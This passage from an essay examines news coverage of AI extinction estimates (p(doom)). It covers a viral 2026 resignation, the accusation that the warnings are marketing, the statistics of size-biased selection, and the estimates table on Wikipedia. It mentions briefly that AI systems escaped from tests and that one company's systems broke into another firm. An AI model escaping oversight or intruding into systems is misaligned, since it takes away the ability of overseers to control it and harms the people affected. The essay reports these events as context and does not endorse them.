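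The most careful account came from the technology site The Next Web. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* took two or three paragraphs, more than fits in a headline, to explain that the number was a personal estimate and not a measurement or a company forecast, that many serious researchers put it far lower, and that it was news because of who had given it.

### Why this warning spread and others did not

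Far higher figures had been available for years. Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.9%, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, in July 2025. Gizmodo covered the episode in *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Kokotajlo gave his 70% to The Diary Of A CEO eight weeks before Coxon resigned. None of these caused a reaction close to that of September 2026. The size of the number clearly doesn't explain the difference in reaction, though the difference in reach is impossible to measure because podcast audiences and views on X aren't comparable.

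Earlier resignations are a closer comparison, because they also began as posts on X. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon with Jan Leike, who left OpenAI complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and with Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic warning that "the world is in peril".

| Who resigned | When | Views |
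|---|---|---|
| Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 150 million in about 48 hours |

The number of views Sharma's letter received is uncertain. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million, perhaps because the site counted later. Even by that count, Coxon's 169 million is about 24 times as many.

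Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry for other reasons, above all data centres. Three organisations that track opinion found a shift to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer. On this account, Coxon's message reached people who were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. Lichtenberg thinks the "Overton window", the range of opinions a politician can safely express at a given time, now includes extinction by AI.

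The explanation fits 2023 and 2024, when hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres, but it fits 2026 less well. Sharma resigned in February, just as opinion was turning. In July, after opinion had turned, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about deliberately slowing AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them, but by Lichtenberg's own account the letter had far less effect than Coxon. The polls also don't show that people who dislike data centres spread the post, since someone can object to a higher electricity bill without expecting AI to kill them. X could check whether the early reposts came from accounts that had previously complained about data centres, but outsiders can't.

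Lichtenberg also suggests a "less comfortable" explanation, the availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge how plausible a claim is partly by how often they hear it, so each repetition makes the claim seem more plausible and more likely to be repeated. In the related information cascade, people sensibly stop relying on their own judgement once enough others appear to agree. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post in the first hour, can start either process.

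A cascade almost certainly took place, since nothing gets 100 million views in a day without people copying each other. But the theory doesn't explain why Coxon's post started one and Sharma's didn't, except as luck. It is more useful for showing why the reach of Coxon's post isn't evidence that he is right, since cascades can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

According to paddo, the replies made the difference. Researchers had been resigning with a similar message for two years, and their former colleagues had mostly stayed silent. This time several people who still worked there agreed in public, and one of them gave a number. The timing fits this explanation, since Hubinger replied the same night. It also fits the risk consultant Peter Sandman's view that a warning is more worrying when it comes from someone who seems to have reasons not to give it. Yampolskiy's listeners expect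 a figure like 99.9% from him, but few people expected a serving manager at Anthropic to put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The July letter shows that insiders alone weren't enough, but Hubinger wrote about everyone dying, while the letter called for tools to manage the pace of research.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts more weight on events and planning. He thinks warnings could spread more easily by September than before, because OpenAI's systems had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and produced a major mathematical result. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, which appeared 18 minutes before his first post. According to paddo, three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan came out the same day. Lambert thinks this was normal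 media coordination and that nobody involved expected the result.

Lambert considers the most important factor to be that "fear sells". Fear may sell, but it sold just as well in February, so it can't explain the difference between Sharma and Coxon. The Upworthy experiments also suggest that fear doesn't sell everywhere, although it may matter more on X, which depends on sharing rather than clicks.

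The post probably spread because the public was already uneasy, had spent the summer reading about AI systems that escaped from tests, and then saw people inside a leading company confirm a simple claim about death. With only one such case, it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed, or whether the same post would have gone unnoticed a week earlier.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

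Many people thought they were looking at an advertisement. A company that says its product might destroy humanity is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". The company had suggested in a blog post, days after filing confidentially to go public, that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

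The timing looked even worse in September, when Anthropic was hoping to go public as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described two common interpretations of Hubinger's post, as a disastrous communications mistake and as calculated fear marketing.

Coxon denied in the thread that this was a marketing stunt. He then told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had left before any of his equity vested. Start-ups usually pay employees partly in shares, which become theirs only after a set period. At Anthropic the period was six months, and Coxon left after four. paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, but by that account he also left too early. Forlini accepts that giving up the shares protects him from this criticism.

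Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which is preparing its own offering at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion. If warnings about powerful AI raise the value of every AI company, he could benefit a little. But he accused OpenAI's staff of failing to take the stakes seriously and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models. Neither statement would obviously raise OpenAI's share price, so on the available evidence he was sincere.

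His sacrifice counts against the marketing charge only in his own case, and he gave no estimate. Hubinger, who supplied the number, still worked for Anthropic, as did Marks and Benton, who also replied to him. If the three held shares, as employees of such companies usually do, they stood to gain from a successful offering.

There are several reasons to doubt that Hubinger was advertising, despite his financial interest. The belief is older than the share offering. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Geoffrey Hinton, who doesn't work for Anthropic, has given 10–20%. Hubinger also wrote that his employer had no plan for the central problem and wasn't clearly on track to find one, which would be unusual in an advertisement. The company's statement to CBS was much more conventional and mentioned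 "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

The political reaction was also not what a company would want before a share sale. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty. Nolan pointed out that Anthropic would have to disclose its risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors in any case.

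Newport, a harsh critic of the companies, doesn't think sales explain their behaviour. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing the most dangerous kind of AI agents, those that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, and lose almost none of their expected revenue. He suspects the companies hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it, which would mean their warnings are sincere.

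The charge is more convincing against the company than against individual employees. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he defined so that it didn't require anyone to stop training models. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo complains that Anthropic gave up nothing by agreeing. A sincere warning can still be good for business if it makes a company look powerful and responsible, and Anthropic has presented itself as the responsible company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021.

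Anthropic went public on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's post. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on the first day. The warnings evidently didn't ruin the sale, but it is unknown whether they helped it, because investors had many other reasons to want the shares.

### Whether the attention lasted

No later warning seems to have come close to 169 million views, but interest in the subject continued, including among politicians. Geoffrey Irving published his 50% estimate in October, and later that month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 5–50% in a YouTube interview mainly about AI and mathematics. Jones had addressed his September letter to Andy Burnham, who is now the British prime minister. On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime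 Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Jones's letter and Hubinger's figure may have had little influence on that call, since politicians were also thinking about the summer's escapes from testing.

Christiano's two statements that autumn show how much depends on the circumstances. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, he joined the board of OpenAI, one of the two companies Coxon had accused. He wrote that day that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Axios reported this warning in the second half of an article about Coxon and Hubinger.

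In November, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He had dropped the condition and added a deadline, but he gave no percentage. "High" is too vague to show whether he had become more worried. Most people would call a 5% chance of a plane crash high, and in 2023 Christiano had put the chance of a takeover at 22% in writing, with no such deadline. Forbes Australia, in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), put a "three-year alarm bell" in its headline, where a percentage would normally have gone.

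## How selective reporting can distort the average figure

Someone who follows news about AI will see many estimates over the years and may form a rough idea of what experts think on average. That idea can be badly wrong even if every report is accurate, because it depends on which estimates reach the news.

### A model of filtered news

Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, built a computer model of selective reporting. In the model, the severity of one kind of event, such as hurricane seasons, follows a bell curve. A journalist sees every event and decides which ones to report and how. A reader sees only the reports and uses Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, to revise estimates of the average severity and how much it varies. The reader treats the reports as a fair sample of events.

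The scale's neutral point, zero, is the severity that people regard as normal, which may not be the true average. If hurricanes have become worse and the public hasn't noticed, the true average could be 1.

The journalist can follow any of three practices, separately or together. Hyperbole means reporting an event as more extreme than it is. Extremity bias means reporting only events far from the neutral point, but reporting them truthfully. Fairness, as Mohseni and colleagues use the term, means giving equal weight to the two sides of the neutral point, however many events fall on each. The last column of the table follows from these definitions if the true average and the standard deviation are both 1.

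| Practice | What the journalist does | Average severity in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reports every event as it is | 1.00 |
| Hyperbole | Multiplies every severity by 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Extremity bias | Leaves out events within 1 of the neutral point | 1.66 |
| Equal weight | Pairs each event with one from the other side of the neutral point | 0.38 |

With these settings, a journalist who never says anything false misleads the reader more than one who exaggerates every event by half.

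Mohseni and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, and in each the reader saw 1,000 reports. Readers of unfiltered news learned the truth, so any errors in the other runs came from the filtering. With hyperbole, readers nearly always ended up believing the exaggerated version and overestimated how much events varied. With extremity bias, readers also overestimated the variation if the reports included many mild and many severe seasons but nothing in between. If nearly all the reports were of severe seasons, readers thought that every season was severe and so underestimated the variation.

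Equal weight pulled the reader's average back towards the neutral point. This made the average less accurate when the journalist did nothing else wrong. When the journalist also exaggerated or picked out extremes, it made the average more accurate on the whole, because the errors partly cancelled.

All three practices distorted the average most when the neutral point was far from the truth. This can create a vicious circle, because people's mistaken idea of what is normal determines which events journalists find surprising, and the resulting reports mislead people further.

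### When readers polarise

In a second set of simulations, readers had confirmation bias, a tendency to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. The further a report was from a reader's current estimate, the more likely the reader was to ignore it.

Extremity bias then splits the readers into camps. The journalist's reports form a cluster on each side of the neutral point, with a gap between them. Readers accept most reports from the cluster nearer their starting belief and ignore most of the others, so those who start nearer the upper cluster move further up and those who start nearer the lower one move down. Even two readers with the same starting belief can separate if one happens to see several severe cases first.

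Equal weight can have the same effect, because it also tends to produce two clusters of reports. The average of all the reports is closer to the truth, but that doesn't help readers who ignore the cluster they dislike. Hyperbole spreads the reports out without leaving a gap, so it doesn't divide readers in this way, although it is the only one of the three practices that involves saying something false. The combination of extremity bias, equal weight and confirmation bias was the most misleading.

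These results describe simulated readers with simple habits. They always assume a bell curve, even when the reports they see form two separate clusters. The model's neutral point is also fixed, whereas real people's sense of what is normal changes with the news. Mohseni and colleagues present the model as a source of hypotheses to test.

Another difficulty in applying the model to p(doom) is that it is about events, such as hurricane seasons, while estimates of extinction are opinions. A reader who learned the true average of everyone's p(doom) would know what people think, but the actual risk could still be much higher or lower. The arithmetic of selection is the same for both, though. How often something appears in what people see is proportional to how common it is multiplied by its chance of being seen. *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs* (Brundage, Little and You, 2024), a review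 of research on unrepresentative samples, applies this rule to opinions as well as events.

Unlike measures of a hurricane, probabilities also can't exceed 100%. Nobody can inflate a 90% estimate to 135%, so exaggeration mostly has to change the outcome, as when publicity writers presented Martin Rees's odds for civilisation as odds for the human race. If people think of 5% as normal, an estimate can be up to 95 percentage points above it but only 5 below.

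### Ten estimators

A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are only ten estimators in the world. Five say 1%, three say 10%, one says 30% and one says 90%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 1% and 10%, so it is 5.5%. The mean is:

(5 × 1 + 3 × 10 + 30 + 90) / 10 = 155 / 10 = 15.5%

These figures are close to the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the median answer to the 100-year question was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

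Now suppose that the chance of an estimate being reported rises in proportion to its size. This is size-weighted selection. The person who says 90% gets three times as much coverage as the person who says 30%, and 90 times as much as each person who says 1%. Out of every 155 reports, on average:

- 90 give the figure of 90%
- 30 give the figure of 30%
- 30 give the figure of 10%, ten for each of the three people who chose it
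- 5 give the figure of 1%, one for each of the five people who chose it

The average figure in the reports is:

(90 × 90 + 30 × 30 + 30 × 10 + 5 × 1) / 155 = 9,305 / 155 ≈ 60%

A reader who took these reports as a fair sample would think the average estimate is 60%, almost four times the true mean. Nobody in the group gave a figure near 60%, and nine of the ten gave 30% or less. The median reported figure is even further off, at 90%, because more than half of the reports (90 of 155) give that figure.

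The calculation works for any group. Each figure counts once because it is being averaged and once more because its size determines how often it appears, so the top line adds up the squares of the estimates and the bottom line adds up the estimates themselves. Dividing both by the number of people gives the general formula:

average reported figure = mean of the squares / mean

Here that is 930.5 / 15.5. The variance, which measures how spread out the estimates are, equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The mean of the squares is therefore the square of the mean plus the variance, and dividing by the mean gives an equivalent formula:

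average reported figure = mean + variance / mean

The variance of the ten estimates is 930.5 − 15.5² = 690.25, so:

15.5 + 690.25 / 15.5 ≈ 15.5 + 44.5 = 60%

The second formula shows that the distortion comes from disagreement. If all ten people said 15.5%, the variance would be zero and size-weighted selection would not distort the average. Estimates of extinction range from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, so they are about as vulnerable to this kind of selection as any figures could be.

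Statisticians have long known about this effect. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, gives the example of estimating family size by asking schoolchildren. A family with six children at school is six times as likely to turn up as a family with one, so the average family seems larger than it is. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013), in *Size Bias for One and All*, use a more general form of the formula above and begin with people waiting for a bus. Someone who arrives at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, so the average gap that passengers experience is longer than the average gap between buses.

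### Other ways to choose

No editor multiplies an estimate by anything before deciding whether to print it. But quite ordinary ways of working can have a similar effect.

Suppose a reporter rings five of the ten estimators at random and prints the highest answer. The person who says 90% is among the five half the time, so half of these articles print 90%. Another 28% print 30%, and 22% print 10%. Only one of the 252 possible groups of five consists entirely of people who say 1%. The average printed figure is 55.5%, nearly as high as under size-weighted selection, although the reporter chose whom to ring without bias. Even a reporter who rang only two estimators and printed the higher answer would print 27.6% on average.

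An outlet that wants balance might pair the highest estimate, 90%, with the lowest, 1%, which gives an average of 45.5%. The article looks fair, but it gives the one expert who says 90% the same weight as the five who say 1%, and it leaves out the four in between. If Mohseni and colleagues are right about confirmation bias, worried readers will remember the 90% and sceptical readers the 1%.

Balance also depends on where an editor thinks the middle is. If the editor regards 5% as normal, five estimators give higher figures and five give lower ones, so giving both sides equal space leaves the average at 15.5%. If the editor has come to regard 20% as normal because of years of alarming headlines, only two estimators are above it and eight are below, and equal space raises the average to 32.2%.

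| Rule for choosing among the ten estimators | Average figure readers see |
|---|---|
| Leave out the highest as a crank | 7.2% |
| Report everyone equally | 15.5% |
| Report only figures of 10% or more | 30.0% |
| Give equal space to those above and below 20% | 32.2% |
| Pair the highest with the lowest | 45.5% |
| Ring five at random and print the highest | 55.5% |
| Size-weighted selection | 60.0% |

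Selection can also lower the average. An outlet that left out everyone who said 90% because it considered them too eccentric to quote would give its readers a figure less than half the true mean. Data on whom outlets quote would help show which of these rules is closest to what they do.

### How a reader could undo the selection

A reader who knew that an outlet used size-weighted selection could work out the true mean from its reports. An estimate of 90% appears 90 times as often as it would if every estimate appeared in proportion to 1, so the reader should count each report of it as one ninetieth of a person. In the same way, each report of 10% should count as a tenth of a person. For the 155 reports above:

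90/90 + 30/30 + 30/10 + 5/1 = 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 10

This recovers the ten estimators, with the right number of people at each figure. Dividing the number of reports by this total gives 155 / 10 = 15.5, the true mean. The result is called the harmonic mean, which is the number of figures divided by the sum of their reciprocals (one divided by each figure). The method works for any group in which nobody says zero, because dividing by the size of each figure exactly cancels the extra coverage that larger figures received.

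In practice, a reader needs many reports for the correction to work. The five reports of 1% contribute half of the total of 10, but a reader who sees only ten reports has a 72% chance of missing all five. A reader who misses them will typically estimate about 30%, twice the true figure.

Collecting more reports also cannot recover estimates of zero. Arratia and colleagues show that size-weighting produces the same result whether or not the original group contains zeros. If ten more estimators thought extinction was impossible, the true mean would halve to 7.75%, but the reports would be the same and the correction would still give 15.5%. An estimate below 0.01%, like Yann LeCun's, would appear less than once for every 9,000 reports of 90%.

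The biggest problem is that readers have to know the selection rule. If an outlet reported all ten estimators equally and a reader applied the harmonic mean anyway, the result would be 1.9%, about an eighth of the true mean. If the outlet printed the highest of five answers and the reader assumed size-weighted selection, the result would be 24.6%, which is too high. Readers can't tell from the reports alone which correction to use. If 58% of the reported figures are 90%, that could come from size-weighted selection among these ten people, or from fair reporting of a group in which 58% of people really say 90%. Rao makes the general point that valid statistical conclusions depend on detailed knowledge of how the data were obtained.

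Real readers are in a much worse position than this. Outlets differ in how they choose figures, and readers see only the ones that platforms and friends pass on. No outlet lists the estimators it decided not to quote, and its editors may not know what rule they follow when choosing.

### What people do when they don't know the rule

In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) tested in a laboratory how people handle this. Each of 186 students had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, with 10, 40 or 60 red balls equally likely. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, replacing each before the next draw. It showed the student every red ball but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The student then guessed how many balls in the urn were red, and could win 10 euros for a correct guess.

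This rule makes an urn with only 10 red balls look slightly more than half red, so someone who trusted the sample would often guess that it held 60 red balls.

A third of the students knew the exact rule, and they guessed 60 in 31.3% of cases, close to the correct rate of 33.3%. Another third knew only that they weren't seeing every ball, and they guessed 60 in 53.1% of cases. The rest didn't know that the computer was hiding some balls, and they guessed 60 in 56.6%. A general warning therefore made almost no difference to the guesses. All three groups were also about equally confident, and their confidence grew from round to round even as the samples became less believable. The students who did best on a test of careful thinking were, if anything, more likely to be misled when they didn't know the rule, because they followed the biased sample more consistently.

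Other experiments have similar results. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants used the average of what they saw as the average of everything. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, participants saw examples of successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and then bet on a new company. Those who saw dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

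This is fairly strong evidence that adding "estimates vary widely" to an article about a 90% estimate won't do much to correct the impression. Telling readers that the median researcher says 5% should help more, because they then don't have to adjust for the selection themselves. However, the experiments used balls and start-ups, and Brundage and colleagues note that few if any studies have directly tested whether people neglect selection in the same way outside the laboratory.

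### Readers who allow for unusual news

Economists have also studied readers who do understand how journalists choose what to report. *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* (Nimark, 2013) starts from the old rule that a dog biting a man isn't news but a man biting a dog is. In its model, the public is more likely to get a report about the economy when something unusual has happened, and everyone knows this. The report is also imprecise, so people have to decide how far to trust it.

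Such readers learn something from the mere existence of a report. Nimark gives the example of a Bloomberg Television segment about the shares whose prices moved most that day. A viewer who hears that a company is on the segment can guess, before hearing the number, that its price has moved a lot. The viewer can also infer that a company that isn't mentioned probably had an ordinary day.

Knowing the rule makes these readers react more strongly to a report. They find a large change easier to believe, because large changes are what journalists report. It can also leave them less certain than if they had heard nothing. Suppose that the variance of some quantity is 1 in periods with no report and 5 in periods with one, roughly the ratio that Nimark estimated for American productivity shocks, and that the error in the report has a variance of 2. After the report, the reader's remaining uncertainty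 is:

1 / (1/5 + 1/2) ≈ 1.43

Without a report, the figure would have been 1. The report provides information, but it also shows that extreme values are likely in this period, and the second effect is larger here.

Allowing for selection makes Nimark's reader react more, but it should lead a reader of the ten estimators to correct the average downwards, because the two readers want to know different things. Nimark's reader wants to know about the one thing in the report, and its newsworthiness is a sign that it was extreme. The other reader wants to know about the whole group, most of which never made the news. Someone who hears only that a senior AI researcher has "gone public" with an estimate should guess that the figure is high and that the researchers nobody quotes have more ordinary views.

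A journalist who follows Nimark's rule looks for rare answers, whether or not they are alarming, and among the ten estimators the rare answers are the high ones. If each of the four different answers were equally likely to be reported, regardless of how many people gave it, the average reported figure would be 32.75%, more than twice the true mean. In a group where nearly everyone said 90%, the same preference for rare answers would favour the sceptics.

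The evidence that the economy works this way is mixed. Nimark fitted the model to 117 quarters of American data, and it fitted the data far better than a version in which the size of shocks stayed constant. But a version in which the public always got a report, whether or not anything unusual had happened, fitted slightly better than Nimark's model, which Nimark acknowledges may cast doubt on the mechanism.

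A more direct test comes from news about inflation, which American media cover more when it is high. Chahrour, Shapiro and Wilson (2025), in *News Selection and Household Inflation Expectations*, reasoned that people who know this will treat any story about inflation as a sign that it is high. A story about rising prices should then raise their inflation expectations both because it appeared and because of what it says. With a story about falling prices, these two effects work against each other and may cancel out. Survey data from American households fitted the prediction. People who heard news of higher prices raised their inflation forecasts by about 0.4 percentage points, while news of lower prices had no significant effect.

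These households seem to have allowed for selection better than the students with the urns, perhaps because they had years of experience with both prices and news about prices. A simpler explanation is that bad news makes more of an impression than good news. Either way, a reassuring article about p(doom) may not reassure people much, because readers who learn that an expert puts the chance of human extinction at only 1% also learn that the risk is getting news coverage.

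## Whether coverage favours the most extreme estimators

Many people believe that the media give the most attention to the estimators with the most alarming figures. This is hard to test because estimators differ in much more than their figures. Elon Musk, for example, would get plenty of coverage even if he had never mentioned extinction. A fair test has to compare people of similar standing to see whether those with higher figures get more coverage. If coverage depends only on a person's fame or job, the belief is wrong.

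Coverage could also favour both extremes, so that people who put the risk of extinction near 0% or near 100% appear often and people who put it at 10% rarely do. Readers would then overestimate how much experts disagree, but not necessarily how worried they are.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often news outlets quote each estimator, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Why confident experts get attention

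The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from hundreds of political experts over about 20 years and scored them for accuracy. In *Expert political judgment* (2006), he reports that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28).

The coefficient r measures how closely two traits go together. It is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if one rises in exact step with the other. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one trait that the other accounts for:

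0.37² ≈ 14%

0.28² ≈ 8%

Balance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence between experts. If both traits follow bell curves, the less balanced of two randomly chosen experts will be the more prominent about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. That is a weak preference, though it could add up over thousands of television bookings.

Tetlock thinks that overconfident experts may attract the media because they are more quotable, and that they may also be keener to seek attention. Only the first explanation involves a choice by the media. The second could easily apply to extinction, since someone convinced that it is imminent has a strong reason to accept invitations to speak about it.

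In an interview with the radio show Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock described a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other explains the forces for and against change and expects things to stay much as they are. Tetlock thinks the producer will obviously pick the first.

The first expert is both more confident and more alarming, but confidence and alarm are different things. People are overconfident when they are right less often than they expect to be. In the same interview, Tetlock said that when political experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A high estimate of extinction is overconfident only if the evidence doesn't justify it, and a very low one can be overconfident too. Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% leaves less room for error than Roman Yampolskiy's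 99.9%. Even though a 50% estimate is the least confident answer to a yes-or-no question, it sounds frightening when the question is about extinction.

Tetlock's correlation therefore suggests that the media will favour people at both ends of the scale. It gives no reason to expect more coverage for an estimate of 50% than for one of 5%.

His other results also show exaggeration in both directions. In an essay on the research, Tetlock compares optimistic "boomsters" with pessimistic "doomsters" between 1985 and 2005. The boomsters gave a 65% chance to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, while the doomsters gave a 70% chance to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Tetlock writes that the media gave lavish attention to people who claimed too much, but he does not say that doomsters got more of it than boomsters. The predictions were about markets and the fate of countries,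 so they are weak evidence on whether anyone's p(doom) is too high.

### Wikipedia's table of estimates

Wikipedia has a table of p(doom) figures from named people, and other writers rely on it. Four days after Evan Hubinger's September 2026 post, the programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, took Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% from the page.

On 5 December 2026 the table listed 39 people. It gave only "more than 0%" for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which leaves 37 usable figures. The results below use the midpoint of each range, 80% for "more than 80%", and 1% for "less than 1%". The second column shows answers to the question with a 100-year limit in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers.

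| | Wikipedia's table (37 people) | Survey of researchers (655 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 5% |
| Mean | 36.2% | 14.4% |
| Share of people at 20% or more | 51% | About 25% |
| Share of people at 0.1% or less | 8% | About 25% |

The two shares for the survey are inferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points. Most people answer in round numbers, so that range probably ran from 0.1% to 20%, which would put a quarter of the researchers at or below 0.1% and a quarter at or above 20%.

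The people in the table are about twice as likely as researchers to give 20% or more, and about a third as likely to give 0.1% or less. Fifteen of the 37 give 50% or higher. If some selection process favoured extreme figures for this table, it favoured mainly high ones.

How one handles the ranges affects the results, but not enough to remove the gap. Taking the bottom of every range gives a median of 10% and a mean of 31%, while taking the top gives 25% and 41%. Changing one person's estimate can also move the median substantially. Replacing Geoffrey Hinton's overall 10–20% with his personal impression of more than 50%, which the table also lists, raises the median for the whole group from 20% to 27.5%.

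### Whether size-weighted selection fits

Under size-weighted selection, the average reported figure is the true mean plus the variance (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the mean. To turn the survey's mean of 14.4% into the table's 36.2%, the researchers' answers would need a standard deviation of:

√((36.2 − 14.4) × 14.4) ≈ 17.7 percentage points

The actual standard deviation was 22.2 points. With that much disagreement, size-weighted selection would give an average of:

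14.4 + 22.2² / 14.4 ≈ 48.6%

The table's average is well below this. If someone had filled the table from the survey's respondents, a weaker preference for high estimates would have been enough to produce that average. Suppose 64% of the places went to people in proportion to the size of their estimates and the rest went to people at random. The average would be about 36%, and about three of the 37 people would have estimates of 0.1% or less. The table has three such people: LeCun, the investor Marc Andreessen and the software engineer Grady Booch.

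The close match is weak evidence of how the table came about, because the people in it are not a sample of the survey's respondents and several other processes could give the same numbers.

### Other reasons the table's figures are high

The entries aren't all answers to the same question. Geoffrey Irving's 50% assumes that someone builds superintelligence, and Paul Christiano's 50% includes futures in which most people survive. Holden Karnofsky, former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90% because he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that very powerful AI arrived soon. He wasn't giving an estimate, but taking the midpoint turns his remark into a 50% chance of doom. Jan Leike's 10–90% has the same problem.

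Leaving out these four people lowers the mean only to 34.6%, but the median to 15%. Most of the other figures also lack a precise definition, so one can't convert them all into answers to the same question. Some are also old. The table dates the 5–50% from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, to May 2025, but its source is a written interview from May 2011.

A better explanation is that worried people are more likely to publish a number. Someone who finds the idea of extinction by AI silly has little reason to work out a p(doom), and even less to announce it. Of the 15 people at 50% or more, 14 are known at least partly for working on or writing about the dangers of AI. The exception is Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least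 concerned about catastrophe. Self-selection can have a very large effect, as it did with the Harvard audience whose average was 50.5% before the talks.

It also matters who gets asked. At least four of the table's figures, 5%, 12%, 85% and 85%, come from the podcast Doom Debates.

Wikipedia's rules may add to the effect. Editors need a published source for each entry, and they prefer people who are already well known. They can't cite a researcher who answers 1% in an anonymous survey, but they can easily include someone who became famous by warning about extinction. This overlaps with selection by the media, because a list built from published coverage repeats its publishers' choices. The table dates Christiano's 50% to 3 May 2023, when the Independent put that figure in a headline, rather than 27 April, when he published his own breakdown. Writers who consult the table, as Ronacher did,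 then pass on the same choices.

The gap between the table and the survey means that the public estimates people come across are a poor guide to what researchers think. But the gap could exist even if every journalist were neutral, because the people who speak up would still be more worried than those who don't.

### Which researchers reporters quote

The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* comes closest to a count of who gets coverage. It looks at the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, and counts how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets mentioned each one between 1980 and September 2019.

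The top ten academics received 76.9% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the academics in each country received none. How often other scholars had cited a person's work made no detectable difference. The strongest predictor was a tie to industry. The 16% of academics who had one received 64.8% of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others. Using a statistical model that allowed for other differences, the researchers estimated the advantage at 20 to 35 times, but with a lot of uncertainty.

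Companies have large press offices, which may explain part of this. They also hire academics who are already famous, so their fame may predate the job. Journalists told the institute that they return to people who reliably give quick, usable quotes. One tabloid reporter admitted to building articles from quotes that other reporters had gathered. These habits could spread a striking p(doom) from one article to many, as happened with Christiano's, but they would do the same for any figure from someone already in the news.

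The count ended before the public had heard of p(doom), and it didn't record anyone's opinions. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found the same preference for industry in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. People who worked for commercial technology companies made up 67% of those quoted. The newspaper tended to call them experts, and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics or outsiders.

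If company insiders get most of the attention, readers will mostly see insiders' estimates. In Wikipedia's table, Musk's estimate is 10–20% and Amodei's is 10–25%. Both are higher than the median researcher's 5%, but far lower than Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

### A small count from September 2026

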